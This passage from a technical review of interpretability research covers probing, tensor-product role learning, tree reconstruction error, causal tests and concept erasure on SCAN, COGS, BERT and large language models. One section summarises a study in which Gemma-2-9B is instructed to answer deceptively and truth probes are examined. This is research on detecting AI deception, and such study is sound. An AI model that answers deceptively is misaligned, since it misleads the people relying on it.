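The explanation given in the earlier attempt was that such phrases helped by changing the order of words and the numbering of variables in the output. If so, adding them to subjects alone should have worked just as well, but accuracy fell back to nearly zero. Moisio and colleagues think "painting" phrases help when they appear in both positions because they show that different kinds of noun phrase are interchangeable. The 32% average has a standard deviation of almost 18 points, so the benefit varies greatly between runs. The last two rows are less interesting because "painting" works like one more preposition there, and the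 model only has to handle new words in a familiar structure.

More data of the same kind doesn't have this effect. Moisio and colleagues built a version of COGS with a slightly different output format, on which accuracy was 2.1%. With 60% more sentences, made by swapping words in existing ones, accuracy was 1.7%.

Moisio and colleagues also note a problem with the other two structural types, nested clauses and nested phrases. COGS formulas refer to words by their position, so longer sentences need variable numbers that never occurred in training. A model trained from scratch can't learn these numbers, which makes both types practically impossible for it. A probe avoids this problem because it selects from a fixed list of roles and doesn't output variables. The output format could therefore account for some of the gap between Yao and Koller's extended probe and the parser. It can't account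 for all of it, because BART still scored no higher than 22% on the nested types when its output was syntax trees or parts of speech, which contain no variables.

Models also have difficulty with phrases moved to positions other than the subject. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) moved phrases from the thing given to the recipient, as in changing "Emma gave the girl a cake in the box" to "Emma gave the girl in the box a cake". Ten encoder-decoder Transformers, trained from scratch on a revised version of COGS, averaged 13% accuracy on such sentences, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points. Adding such sentences to the training set did not improve accuracy on modified subjects. The models seem to learn separately where each phrase can go, which fits Moisio and colleagues' view that they never learn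 a general category of noun phrase.

None of these behavioural results shows whether the missing category would be in the encoder or the decoder. A probe trained on the roles of nouns could help if it also tested generalisation. Moisio and colleagues' models trained with "painting" phrases in both positions and in subjects only would make a good pair, because they have the same architecture and very similar training data but score 32% and 0.2%. A researcher could train probes on the original COGS sentences and test them on modified subjects. If the probe succeeded only on the better model's encoder, the extra phrases would have changed how the encoder marks roles. If it did equally well on both, the difference would more likely lie in the decoder. Role learning, which other researchers have applied to SCAN models, tries to describe the whole encoding instead of testing one label at a time.

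## Can the encoding of a sentence be written as a formula over its parts?

A linear probe predicts one property from an encoding, whereas the reverse probe of Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the whole encoding from a list of properties. Several other methods apply the same idea to sentences. The researcher writes a formula that builds a vector from a sentence's words and their positions, fits it to the network's encodings, and checks how well it reproduces them. Fitting the formula includes learning the vector each word contributes and, in one method, what counts as the word's position.

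### Fillers, roles and tensor products

Most of this research uses a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It treats a sentence as a set of fillers, usually words, each paired with a role, which is the position the filler occupies. Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table that multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$. The tensor product representation of a sentence $S$ is the sum of these tables over its words:

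$$T(S) = \sum_t f_{w_t} \otimes r_t$$

Take the command "jump and walk", and ignore "and" to keep the example small. Let the fillers be $f_{\text{jump}} = (1, 2)$ and $f_{\text{walk}} = (3, 1)$, and the roles $r_{\text{first}} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{\text{second}} = (1, 1)$. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

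"Walk and jump" gives a different table, with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). Just adding the two word vectors would have given (4, 3) for both commands.

To find which verb came first, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with $r_{\text{first}}$ and 0 with $r_{\text{second}}$. Here (1, −1) works. Multiplying the first table by it gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is the vector for "jump". This procedure, called unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

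A trained network has no reason to lay out its numbers as such a table, so researchers add a linear map $W$ and a constant $b$ that turn the table into a vector of the right length:

$$\hat{h}(S) = W\,T(S) + b$$

Since $W$ acts on each word's table separately, this is an additive code whose parts are words in roles. "Jump" contributes a different vector as the first verb than as the second.

Unbinding is a linear operation, so a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used this to calculate probes from a fitted formula instead of training them. They studied small recurrent sequence-to-sequence models that copy or reverse six numbers. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones and did badly at the same positions. Yet the formula reproduced the encodings well enough for the decoders to give the right output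 99.97% of the time, averaged over six kinds of model. An encoding can therefore be close to a sum of parts even when linear probes can't fully separate the parts, as in the earlier example of a single number that encodes three parts.

### Learning the roles in SCAN

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) fitted the formula to recurrent networks trained to reproduce their input, using roles that the researchers chose by hand. The right roles are harder to guess for SCAN, because the network might number the words from either end, or separately within each half of the command. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore built a network called ROLE that learns the roles from the encodings.

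They applied it to a GRU, a type of recurrent network, with 100 units. They had trained the GRU on SCAN's random split, and it got 98.47% of test commands right. It had no attention, so everything the decoder knew about a command came from the encoder's final vector. ROLE approximates that vector in four steps:

1. Its own recurrent network reads the command in both directions and gives each word a set of weights over 50 available roles. The weights sum to 1.
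2. It averages the 50 role vectors with those weights to get the word's role vector.
3. It combines each word's filler vector with its role vector, adds the results, and applies $W$ and $b$.
4. Training adjusts all of these components to reduce the squared distance to the GRU's encoding.

A penalty pushes each word towards a single role and discourages two words from sharing a role. One term is $\sum_\rho a_\rho(1 - a_\rho)$, where $a_\rho$ is a word's weight on role $\rho$. This term is 0 when one role has all the weight and 0.5 when two roles have half each.

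This training uses neither the decoder nor the correct action sequences. Afterwards, Soulos and colleagues give the decoder ROLE's vector in place of the encoder's. Substitution accuracy is the share of commands for which the decoder then produces the entire correct output. This measure is more useful than squared distance alone, because a small error could still blur the difference between "twice" and "thrice", while a larger one might lie in directions that don't affect the decoder's output. In Zhang and McCoy's recurrent models, for example, the formula left about 6% of the variance unexplained but caused almost no errors.

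The table compares learned roles with roles that Soulos and colleagues defined by hand, using "left" in "jump left after walk twice" as the example.

| Roles | Role of "left" | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, weighted average | mostly role 8 | 94.8% |
| Learned, one role per word | role 8 | 92.4% |
| Neighbouring words | between "jump" and "after" | 44.0% |
| Position from both ends | second from left, fourth from right | 10.7% |
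| Position from the right | fourth | 7.0% |
| Position from the left | second | 6.7% |
| Same role for every word | the only role | 4.5% |
| Position in a tree | path from the top of the tree | 4.3% |

For the second row, Soulos and colleagues kept only each word's strongest role and refitted the rest of the formula. Without refitting, accuracy averaged 81.7% and varied considerably between runs. Assigning roles by position in a tree did no better than giving every word the same role, which is some evidence that the network doesn't organise commands according to a grammar.

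ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues used the training commands to write 47 rules by hand that predict which role each word gets. The rules predict every word's role correctly in 98.7% of commands, and do equally well on the test set.

Some of the rules make sense. Only the word "and" gets role 30, while role 17 appears in every command with "after" and in no others. These two roles show whether a command has two halves and in which order to carry them out. Most other roles mark a position within one half. For instance, the last word before "after" gets role 8, and the last word of the whole command gets role 46. Marking the last word of each half is useful because "twice" and "thrice" can appear only there.

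Other rules are stranger. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", "jump" has role 10 and "opposite" has role 17. If the final word changes to "twice", the two words swap roles. So what "jump" contributes to the encoding depends on a word three places later, even though "jump" means the same thing in both commands. Soulos and colleagues suggest that such complicated roles might explain why these networks fail on SCAN's harder splits. They propose testing whether models that generalise better have simpler roles, but they did not run this test.

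### Swapping one part for another

Replacing the whole encoding does not show whether the decoder treats its parts separately. Soulos and colleagues tested this by editing the GRU's own encodings. To turn "left" into "right" in the command above, where "left" has role 36, they computed

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{left}} \otimes r_{36}) + W(f_{\text{right}} \otimes r_{36})$$

and gave $h'$ to the decoder. In one example they made five such swaps in a row, replacing "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The decoder produced the correct actions after each swap. Soulos and colleagues describe accuracy as high even for long series of swaps, with a standard deviation below one percentage point across three runs.

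The most convincing edits swap one verb for another. None of the 47 rules depends on which verb a command contains, so each of these edits replaces a single term in the sum. The output then changes as if the input had contained the other verb, which is direct evidence that the decoder uses a separate part of the encoding for the verb.

The evidence is weaker for "twice" and "thrice". When a swap changed the roles of other words, Soulos and colleagues updated those words too. Changing the final "thrice" to "twice" in the same command would also require replacing the terms for "jump" and "opposite". They did not swap "and" or "after", because changing either word alters many roles. The decoder's response to the overall structure of a command therefore remains largely untested.

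### How much of the structure comes from ROLE itself?

ROLE assigns roles with a recurrent network that takes the entire command as input. In principle, this network could encode the whole command in one word's role vector, and $W$ could then convert that vector into the GRU's encoding. In that case, a close fit would show little about whether the encoding has parts.

Limiting each word to one of 16 roles makes it much harder to encode the identity of the whole command in the roles, and substitution accuracy was still 92.4%. But it is still possible. An average SCAN command has 7.25 words, so its sequence of roles could carry up to 7.25 × 4 = 29 bits, and about 14 bits are enough to identify any of the 20,910 commands.

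The best evidence that ROLE did not use the roles to encode the whole command is that 47 readable rules describe them. SCAN's commands contain 151,688 words in total, so in the worst case, describing the roles would take a separate rule for each word in each command. If the roles had encoded the whole command, so few rules would be unlikely to describe them.

Soulos and colleagues also note that nothing in the GRU's design or training favours discrete parts, so they attribute whatever structure ROLE finds to what the GRU learned. ROLE does not find such structure in every model. In tests on InferSent and Skip-thought, two models that encode English sentences, learned roles reduced the squared error by only 7% for InferSent and increased it by 5% for Skip-thought, compared with giving every word the same role.

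This mostly answers the objection. The GRU's encodings of 20,910 commands really do lie close to sums of at most 13 × 16 = 208 vectors, one for each pair of word and role. What is missing is the comparison with an untrained encoder that ordinary probes need. If a recurrent network were completely linear, its final vector would be exactly a sum of one contribution per word, with position from the right as the role:

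$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{T-t} B\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of word $t$, and $A$ and $B$ are the network's weights. A GRU with small random weights is probably close to linear, so some of the additive structure may exist before training. Training must have changed this structure, because position from the right gives only 7% substitution accuracy for the trained GRU. A researcher could measure how much training contributed by fitting ROLE to an untrained GRU encoder and training a new decoder to read its encodings.

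### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more general measure, tree reconstruction error. The researcher supplies a tree for each input and chooses an operation $*$ that combines two vectors. Each basic part $i$ gets a vector $\eta_i$, and the operation builds up larger phrases:

$$\hat{f}_\eta(i) = \eta_i, \qquad \hat{f}_\eta(\langle d, d' \rangle) = \hat{f}_\eta(d) * \hat{f}_\eta(d')$$

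The error is the average distance $\delta$ between the network's encodings $f(x)$ and the best reconstruction of this form:

$$\text{TRE} = \min_\eta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i),\ \hat{f}_\eta(d_i)\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the tree for input $x_i$. For the nine commands such as "jump left" and "walk twice" from earlier, suppose $*$ is addition and $\delta$ is squared distance. The additive code has an error of 0. The conjunctive code, which gives each command its own coordinate, has an error of 4/9, which is half its variance of 8/9.

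That result depends on choosing addition. If $*$ can be any function, it can be a lookup table that returns the right vector for each pair, and the error is then 0 for the conjunctive code as well. Andreas proves that this happens whenever every input has its own tree, so a low error is informative only if the researcher restricts the operation beforehand.

For messages in which order matters, Andreas replaced addition with $\theta * \theta' = A\theta + B\theta'$, where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices. Applying this to a tree with three parts shows how close it is to Smolensky's formula:

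$$\langle x, \langle y, z \rangle\rangle \;\mapsto\; A\eta_x + BA\,\eta_y + BB\,\eta_z$$

Each part's vector is multiplied by a matrix that depends only on its position in the tree, and the results are added. This is a tensor product representation in which the tree determines the roles.

A low error can also come from an encoding that carries no information. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks, each with a speaker that describes two objects to a listener. Lower error correlated with a smaller drop in reward on new objects (r = 0.50), but also with lower reward overall (r = 0.57), largely because many speakers with low error sent the same message whatever they saw. Two pairs earned similar rewards on new objects (0.61 and 0.59) despite errors of 4.30 and 2.96.

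Some encodings are also easier to reconstruct from any set of parts, even the wrong ones. To correct for this, *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), a study of vision models, divides the reconstruction error for an image's real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. This works much like a control task for a probe.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts Andreas's measure to language models by learning a function that predicts the encoding of a phrase from the model's encodings of its two halves. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) uses a related measure for Transformers, homomorphism error, which involves learning a separate function for each modifier, such as "twice".

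### Transformers and withheld pairs

Soulos and colleagues left out Transformers because ROLE needs one vector per sentence and a Transformer produces one per word. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training sequence-to-sequence Transformers whose decoders received only the encoder's first vector. The models copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the formula's substitution accuracy averaged at least 97% on each task, and edits to single letters almost always worked.

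They also studied GPT-OSS-20b, a decoder-only language model, on arithmetic, logic, code and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of the prompt in all 25 layers. Each replacement vector was a sum over the word at that position and all the words before it, using hand-designed roles for each task. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

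Across 31 kinds of edit, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average. One kind, which moved a prepositional phrase from the object of a sentence to its subject, succeeded 89.2% of the time. Models trained on COGS score about zero on this change, but GPT-OSS's pretraining data must have contained many prepositional phrases in both positions.

Even such close fits do not show whether the network combines words and roles systematically. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, $W$ can assign an unrelated vector to every pair, so that the vector for "jump" as the first word has nothing in common with the vector for "jump" as the last. ROLE used 100 numbers per filler and 50 per role for SCAN, which is long enough for this, so its success does not rule out such an encoding.

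McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might leave out C in third place but include C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If the network's vectors for the pairs were unrelated, the formula could at best place the letters from familiar pairs correctly and order the rest by chance, for an accuracy of $1/n!$ with $n$ withheld pairs, or 17% with three. With several pairs withheld, all the models did much better than this except the ordinary Transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

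Another of their experiments shows a weakness of substitution accuracy. They trained a separate decoder to recover a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the real vectors from the middle layer, but 96% of the time with the formula's approximations of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors follow the formula imperfectly and that the approximation removes the noise. That is plausible, but it also means that substitution accuracy can be high even if the formula leaves out whatever causes a network's errors. This matters little for a SCAN network that is right 98% of the time, but it matters more for a network that fails on composed "jump" commands, because its errors are what we want to explain.

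No experiment described here covers that case. Soulos and colleagues trained their GRU on the random split, where almost every kind of combination is familiar, and McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the formula but not from the network. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional encodings only for combinations it has trained on. They compare this with a table of word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training data, training would not have moved its vector to that position.

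The formula could help test this suggestion on SCAN's added-primitive split. A researcher could fit $W$ and the role vectors using commands with the other verbs. If the filler vectors have few enough dimensions, the encoding of the bare command "jump" would then determine $f_{\text{jump}}$, so the formula could predict an encoding for "jump twice". The researcher could run the decoder once on this predicted vector and once on the encoder's own. If only the predicted vector produced JUMP JUMP, the failure would lie in the encoder.

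## Why may a model not use what a probe can read?

Probing studies often move from what an encoding contains to how the network does its task. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can predict the property from the encoding.
2. The property would help with the task.
3. Therefore, the network uses the property to do the task.

Suppose a probe finds which verb "twice" applies to in SCAN commands. The decoder may not rely on what the probe found, even though translating "jump twice and walk" correctly requires this information. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed that models use what probes find.

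A tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that both premises can be true and the conclusion false. It adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, using three hidden units:

$$h = (i+j,\ \ i+j+k,\ \ k), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units have values 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first unit contains $i+j$, which is a natural first step in adding three numbers, and a probe can read it perfectly. But the unit's output weight is zero, so changing the 5 to 100 would leave the answer at 9.

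The argument is valid only with the added premise that a network uses any helpful information it encodes. Training does not ensure this. It adjusts weights to reduce output errors, and this network makes none, so more training would leave the first unit unused. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) also warns that what a probe finds may be a byproduct that plays no role in the computation.

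### Information left over from the input

Every word enters a network as a vector, which may carry distinctions that the task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether such distinctions survive training in models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Ravichander and colleagues trained some models only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help these models choose an answer. They trained other models on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied. They then did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects. The table gives probe accuracy for one type of recurrent encoder, where chance is 50%.

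| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | New word vectors, property varied | New word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference to how well the probe could read it. Much of the readable information came from the pretrained word vectors, since scores were 10 to 20 points lower for models that learned their word vectors from scratch.

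The control was imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser whose tense labels matched those of an existing probing data set only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses were probably included. The probe also had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the scores don't show that the properties were linearly readable.

A second experiment avoids the labelling problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The model got every answer right, and a probe identified which strings contained c with 90.3% accuracy, against a baseline of 50.2%. Smaller encoders did the task equally well but retained less information about c.

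Ravichander and colleagues tried to train the information away by penalising the encoder whenever a second classifier could detect c. That classifier ended up no better than chance, but a new one trained on the finished encodings still detected c at least 94% of the time.

In SCAN, leftover information might even explain part of a probe's results on the scope of "twice", since an untrained recurrent encoder's encodings also depend on word order.

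### A property correlated with the one in use

A probe trained to find grammatical subjects may instead be detecting the noun just before the verb. The network might well use that information, but it would be using word order, not grammatical roles.

In an extreme case, Ravichander and colleagues inserted c into both strings exactly when they began with the same letter. The model could then solve the task either by comparing the first letters or by checking for c. The model scored 100% on the task, and the probe for c also scored 100%. Neither score shows which rule the model learned. Finding out would require testing it on strings for which the two rules give different answers.

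### Redundant copies

An encoding may contain the same information twice, and the probe may read one copy while the later layers read the other. Let $z$ be 1 if "twice" applies to "jump" and −1 if it applies to "walk", and suppose the encoding is $h = (z, z)$. The output layer reads the first coordinate, and the probe reads the second.

| Encoding | Verb repeated in the output | Verb predicted by the probe |
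|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from "jump twice and walk" | jump | jump |
| (1, −1), after flipping the second coordinate | jump | walk |
| (−1, 1), after flipping the first coordinate | walk | jump |

If a researcher flips the coordinate that the probe reads, the output won't change, because the network uses a different copy of scope from the one the probe found. The output still depends entirely on scope, so it would be wrong to conclude from this test that the network doesn't use it.

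With two identical copies, a linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights would read both equally, and an edit along its direction would change both. The problem becomes realistic when one copy is noisier. If the noise in the two coordinates is independent and normally distributed, the best linear weights are inversely proportional to its variance:

$$w_1 : w_2 = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} : \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

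With variances of 1 and 0.01, the probe gives the second coordinate 100 times as much weight as the first. The smallest edit that reverses the probe's score then changes (1, 1) to about (0.98, −1.02), so the first coordinate, which the output layer uses, barely changes.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found redundancy of this kind in BERT, a pretrained encoder-only Transformer. They split each word's 768-number representation into halves and estimated how much information each half contained about the word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and both together only 2.7. If the halves had contained separate information, the total would have been 4.8.

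Tucker and colleagues then showed that this redundancy can hide a model's use of a property. Earlier researchers had edited the encodings of ambiguous sentences until a probe read a different syntax tree from them. In a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, these edits had no clear effect on the answers. Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes that had a random subset of their inputs switched off at each training step, so that they couldn't depend on a single copy of the property. Edits based on these probes shifted the model's answers toward those expected under the new tree, and by more than edits based on ordinary probes.

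Switching off inputs also made the probes less accurate at reading syntax, so the more accurate probe was the worse guide to what the model used.

### A decoder that never learned to read the property here

A decoder can use a property correctly in familiar sentences and still get it wrong in new ones. In the COGS training data, the subject always comes directly before the verb phrase. Imagine that the encoding of each noun has two coordinates:

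$$h = (2a,\ b)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the noun is next to the verb phrase and −1 otherwise, while $b$ is 1 if the noun is the subject and −1 otherwise. In training, $a$ and $b$ always agree, so every noun has the encoding (2, 1) or (−2, −1). A linear output layer trained by gradient descent from zero weights ends up with weights in the ratio 2 : 1.

In "The cake on the table burned", the encoding of "cake" is (−2, 1) and that of "table" is (2, −1). The output layer scores each noun in proportion to twice its first coordinate plus its second, which gives −3 for "cake" and 3 for "table", so it wrongly rejects "cake" as the subject and accepts "table". A probe whose training data included such sentences would learn to rely on the second coordinate and classify both nouns correctly.

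This may be why Yao and Koller's probes found structure in BART's encoder while the parser failed. The probes had been trained on part of the COGS generalisation set, but the parser had never seen those sentences. A similar mismatch occurs in machine translation. Ravichander and colleagues report that Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) extracted tense from a translation system's encoder but found that some of this information might be lost in decoding.

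### Probe directions in large language models

Two studies from 2026 compared what probes can decode with what affects a model's answers. Both used decoder-only language models and neither used a compositional benchmark, so they test the general inference that a model uses what a probe can decode, not how models handle SCAN or COGS.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They took a known probe direction $w$ that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly in this setting. To see what the direction consists of, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates an encoding as a sum of features $d_i$, only a few of which are active at a time. If $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, the probe's score is approximately

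$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. They then removed features from the encodings and counted how many answers flipped.

| Removed from the encoding | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
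|---|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |

The features high in both rankings flipped twice as many answers as those most aligned with the probe, but shifted the probe's score much less. The features that most affect a probe's score are therefore not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's answers.

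However, the title of the study claims more than these results support. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the model does use information along that direction. Ranking features by alignment alone ignores how active they are. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 2 adds 0.6. When selection was based on both alignment and activity, the features that moved the probe's score the most also flipped the most answers.

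In the study's appendix, Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights, and all of them were at least 98% accurate on their training data. Yet of the 30 features that mattered most to the probe without a penalty, only about 4 were also in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. Two probes can therefore be almost equally accurate while relying on mostly different features. This makes a probe's weights hard to interpret, and it means that accuracy can't show which features the model relies on.

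Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, asked whether the information a probe can read about a model's errors can help correct them. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer as "overthinking" if it was long and the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts. A linear probe distinguished these from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the more common label.

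Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors, derived from probes or from differences between average encodings, while the model wrote its answers. None of the 29 settings reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. One targeted method changed it by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. The vectors did change 38–56% of the answers in the three settings that Liu examined in detail, but more of these changes introduced errors than corrected them.

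The model may still use the overthinking direction despite this failure, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made little difference. Liu suggests that correct reasoning may depend on the direction itself or on others that overlap with it. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the encodings raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so adding a fixed vector may have failed partly because it is too crude.

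Some of what the probe reads may also be a trace of an error the model has already made, and changing the trace would not undo the error. At the end of the question, before the model began its answer, the probe scored only 54.4% on a task where chance was 50%. Most of what it could read later therefore appeared while the model was writing its answer.

### What linear readability does support

The best defence of linear probes is that the next layer usually starts by multiplying the encoding by a matrix $W$. If changing a property moves the encoding by an amount $\alpha$ in the direction $v$, the result of this multiplication changes by $\alpha Wv$:

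$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

If one row of the next layer's weight matrix $W$ contained the probe's weights, that layer would compute the probe's score in a single step. The next layer could therefore access a linearly readable property directly, but not one that takes several nonlinear steps to extract.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) develops this into an argument about Transformers. Attention applies matrices to the encodings when it moves information between words, and the output layer applies another matrix to score each possible next word. If one of these components reads a property as $w \cdot h$, the property has to affect $w \cdot h$ consistently in every context, so a linear probe could read it too. The proof assumes a decoder-only model, but much of the reasoning carries over to sequence-to-sequence models, because a Transformer decoder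 also applies matrices to the encoder's vectors and a recurrent decoder applies them to its starting state.

They also trained a small Transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same encodings scored only about 20%. In some runs the encodings happened to form a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded. A model can therefore use information that a linear probe largely misses, if the model's later layers are nonlinear enough to extract it.

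Saurez and colleagues argue that a linear probe can read whatever a component uses linearly. The usual probing argument relies on the reverse, that a component uses whatever a probe can read, which doesn't follow. In the addition network, a linear probe reads $i+j$ perfectly, but the output weights cancel it, so it doesn't affect the output. Large matrices rarely cancel a direction completely. The 200 × 200 matrices in Lake and Baroni's decoders probably pass every linearly readable property to the next step, but later steps may still discard it before it affects an action.

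Some evidence suggests that models tend to use the properties that a probe can read more easily. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which Lovering and colleagues used description length to measure how easily a probe could extract various properties. The easier a property was to extract, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it. A good probe score is therefore some evidence of use, but a tendency across many properties can't show whether a network uses a particular one.

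For compositional generalisation, the availability argument is strongest when the probe is trained only on combinations that were also in the decoder's training data. Otherwise the probe may rely on weights that the decoder could not have learned.

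## How can use be tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers test whether a network uses a property by changing that property inside the network and observing the output. They can erase it, so that a probe of a given kind can no longer predict it from the encodings, or they can replace it with the value it has for another input.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT uses a word's part of speech to predict words, then erasing that information should make its predictions worse. They erased it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

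1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete from every encoding the directions that the probe reads.
3. Repeat with a new probe, until a probe does little better than always guessing the most common label.

The repetition deals with redundant copies. If the first probe reads only one copy of a property, a later one will find the other.

Deleting directions can harm a network whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words present in its input. This accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

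| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, random directions deleted | Word prediction, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
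| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries accurately from BERT's encodings, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to establish much. The dependency result is hard to interpret because each encoding has only 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much harm as deleting the 738 chosen to remove dependency information.

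The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in BERT's training, the effect was small but in the opposite direction. Erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

The best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech comes from the kind of errors it made after the erasure. For example, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 hidden function words and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage would also lower accuracy, but it wouldn't necessarily make BERT confuse parts of speech.

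Erasing a property from one layer doesn't remove it from later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on the following layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers could have rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words.

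### Erasure with a single formula

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced INLP's repeated deletions with one formula. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure.

No linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average encoding. One direction has a short proof. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average encoding. If the averages are all equal, the classifier therefore can't do better than giving the same output for every input.

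Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the encodings least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average encoding. The matrix $W$ rescales the encodings so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two labels, the formula reduces to

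$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the encodings. LEACE therefore moves every encoding along the line that connects the class averages.

Suppose an encoder represents each of four SCAN commands as two numbers. The first is 2 for "jump" or −2 for "walk", plus 1 for "twice" or minus 1 for "thrice". The second is 1 for "twice" or −1 for "thrice". We want to erase the verb.

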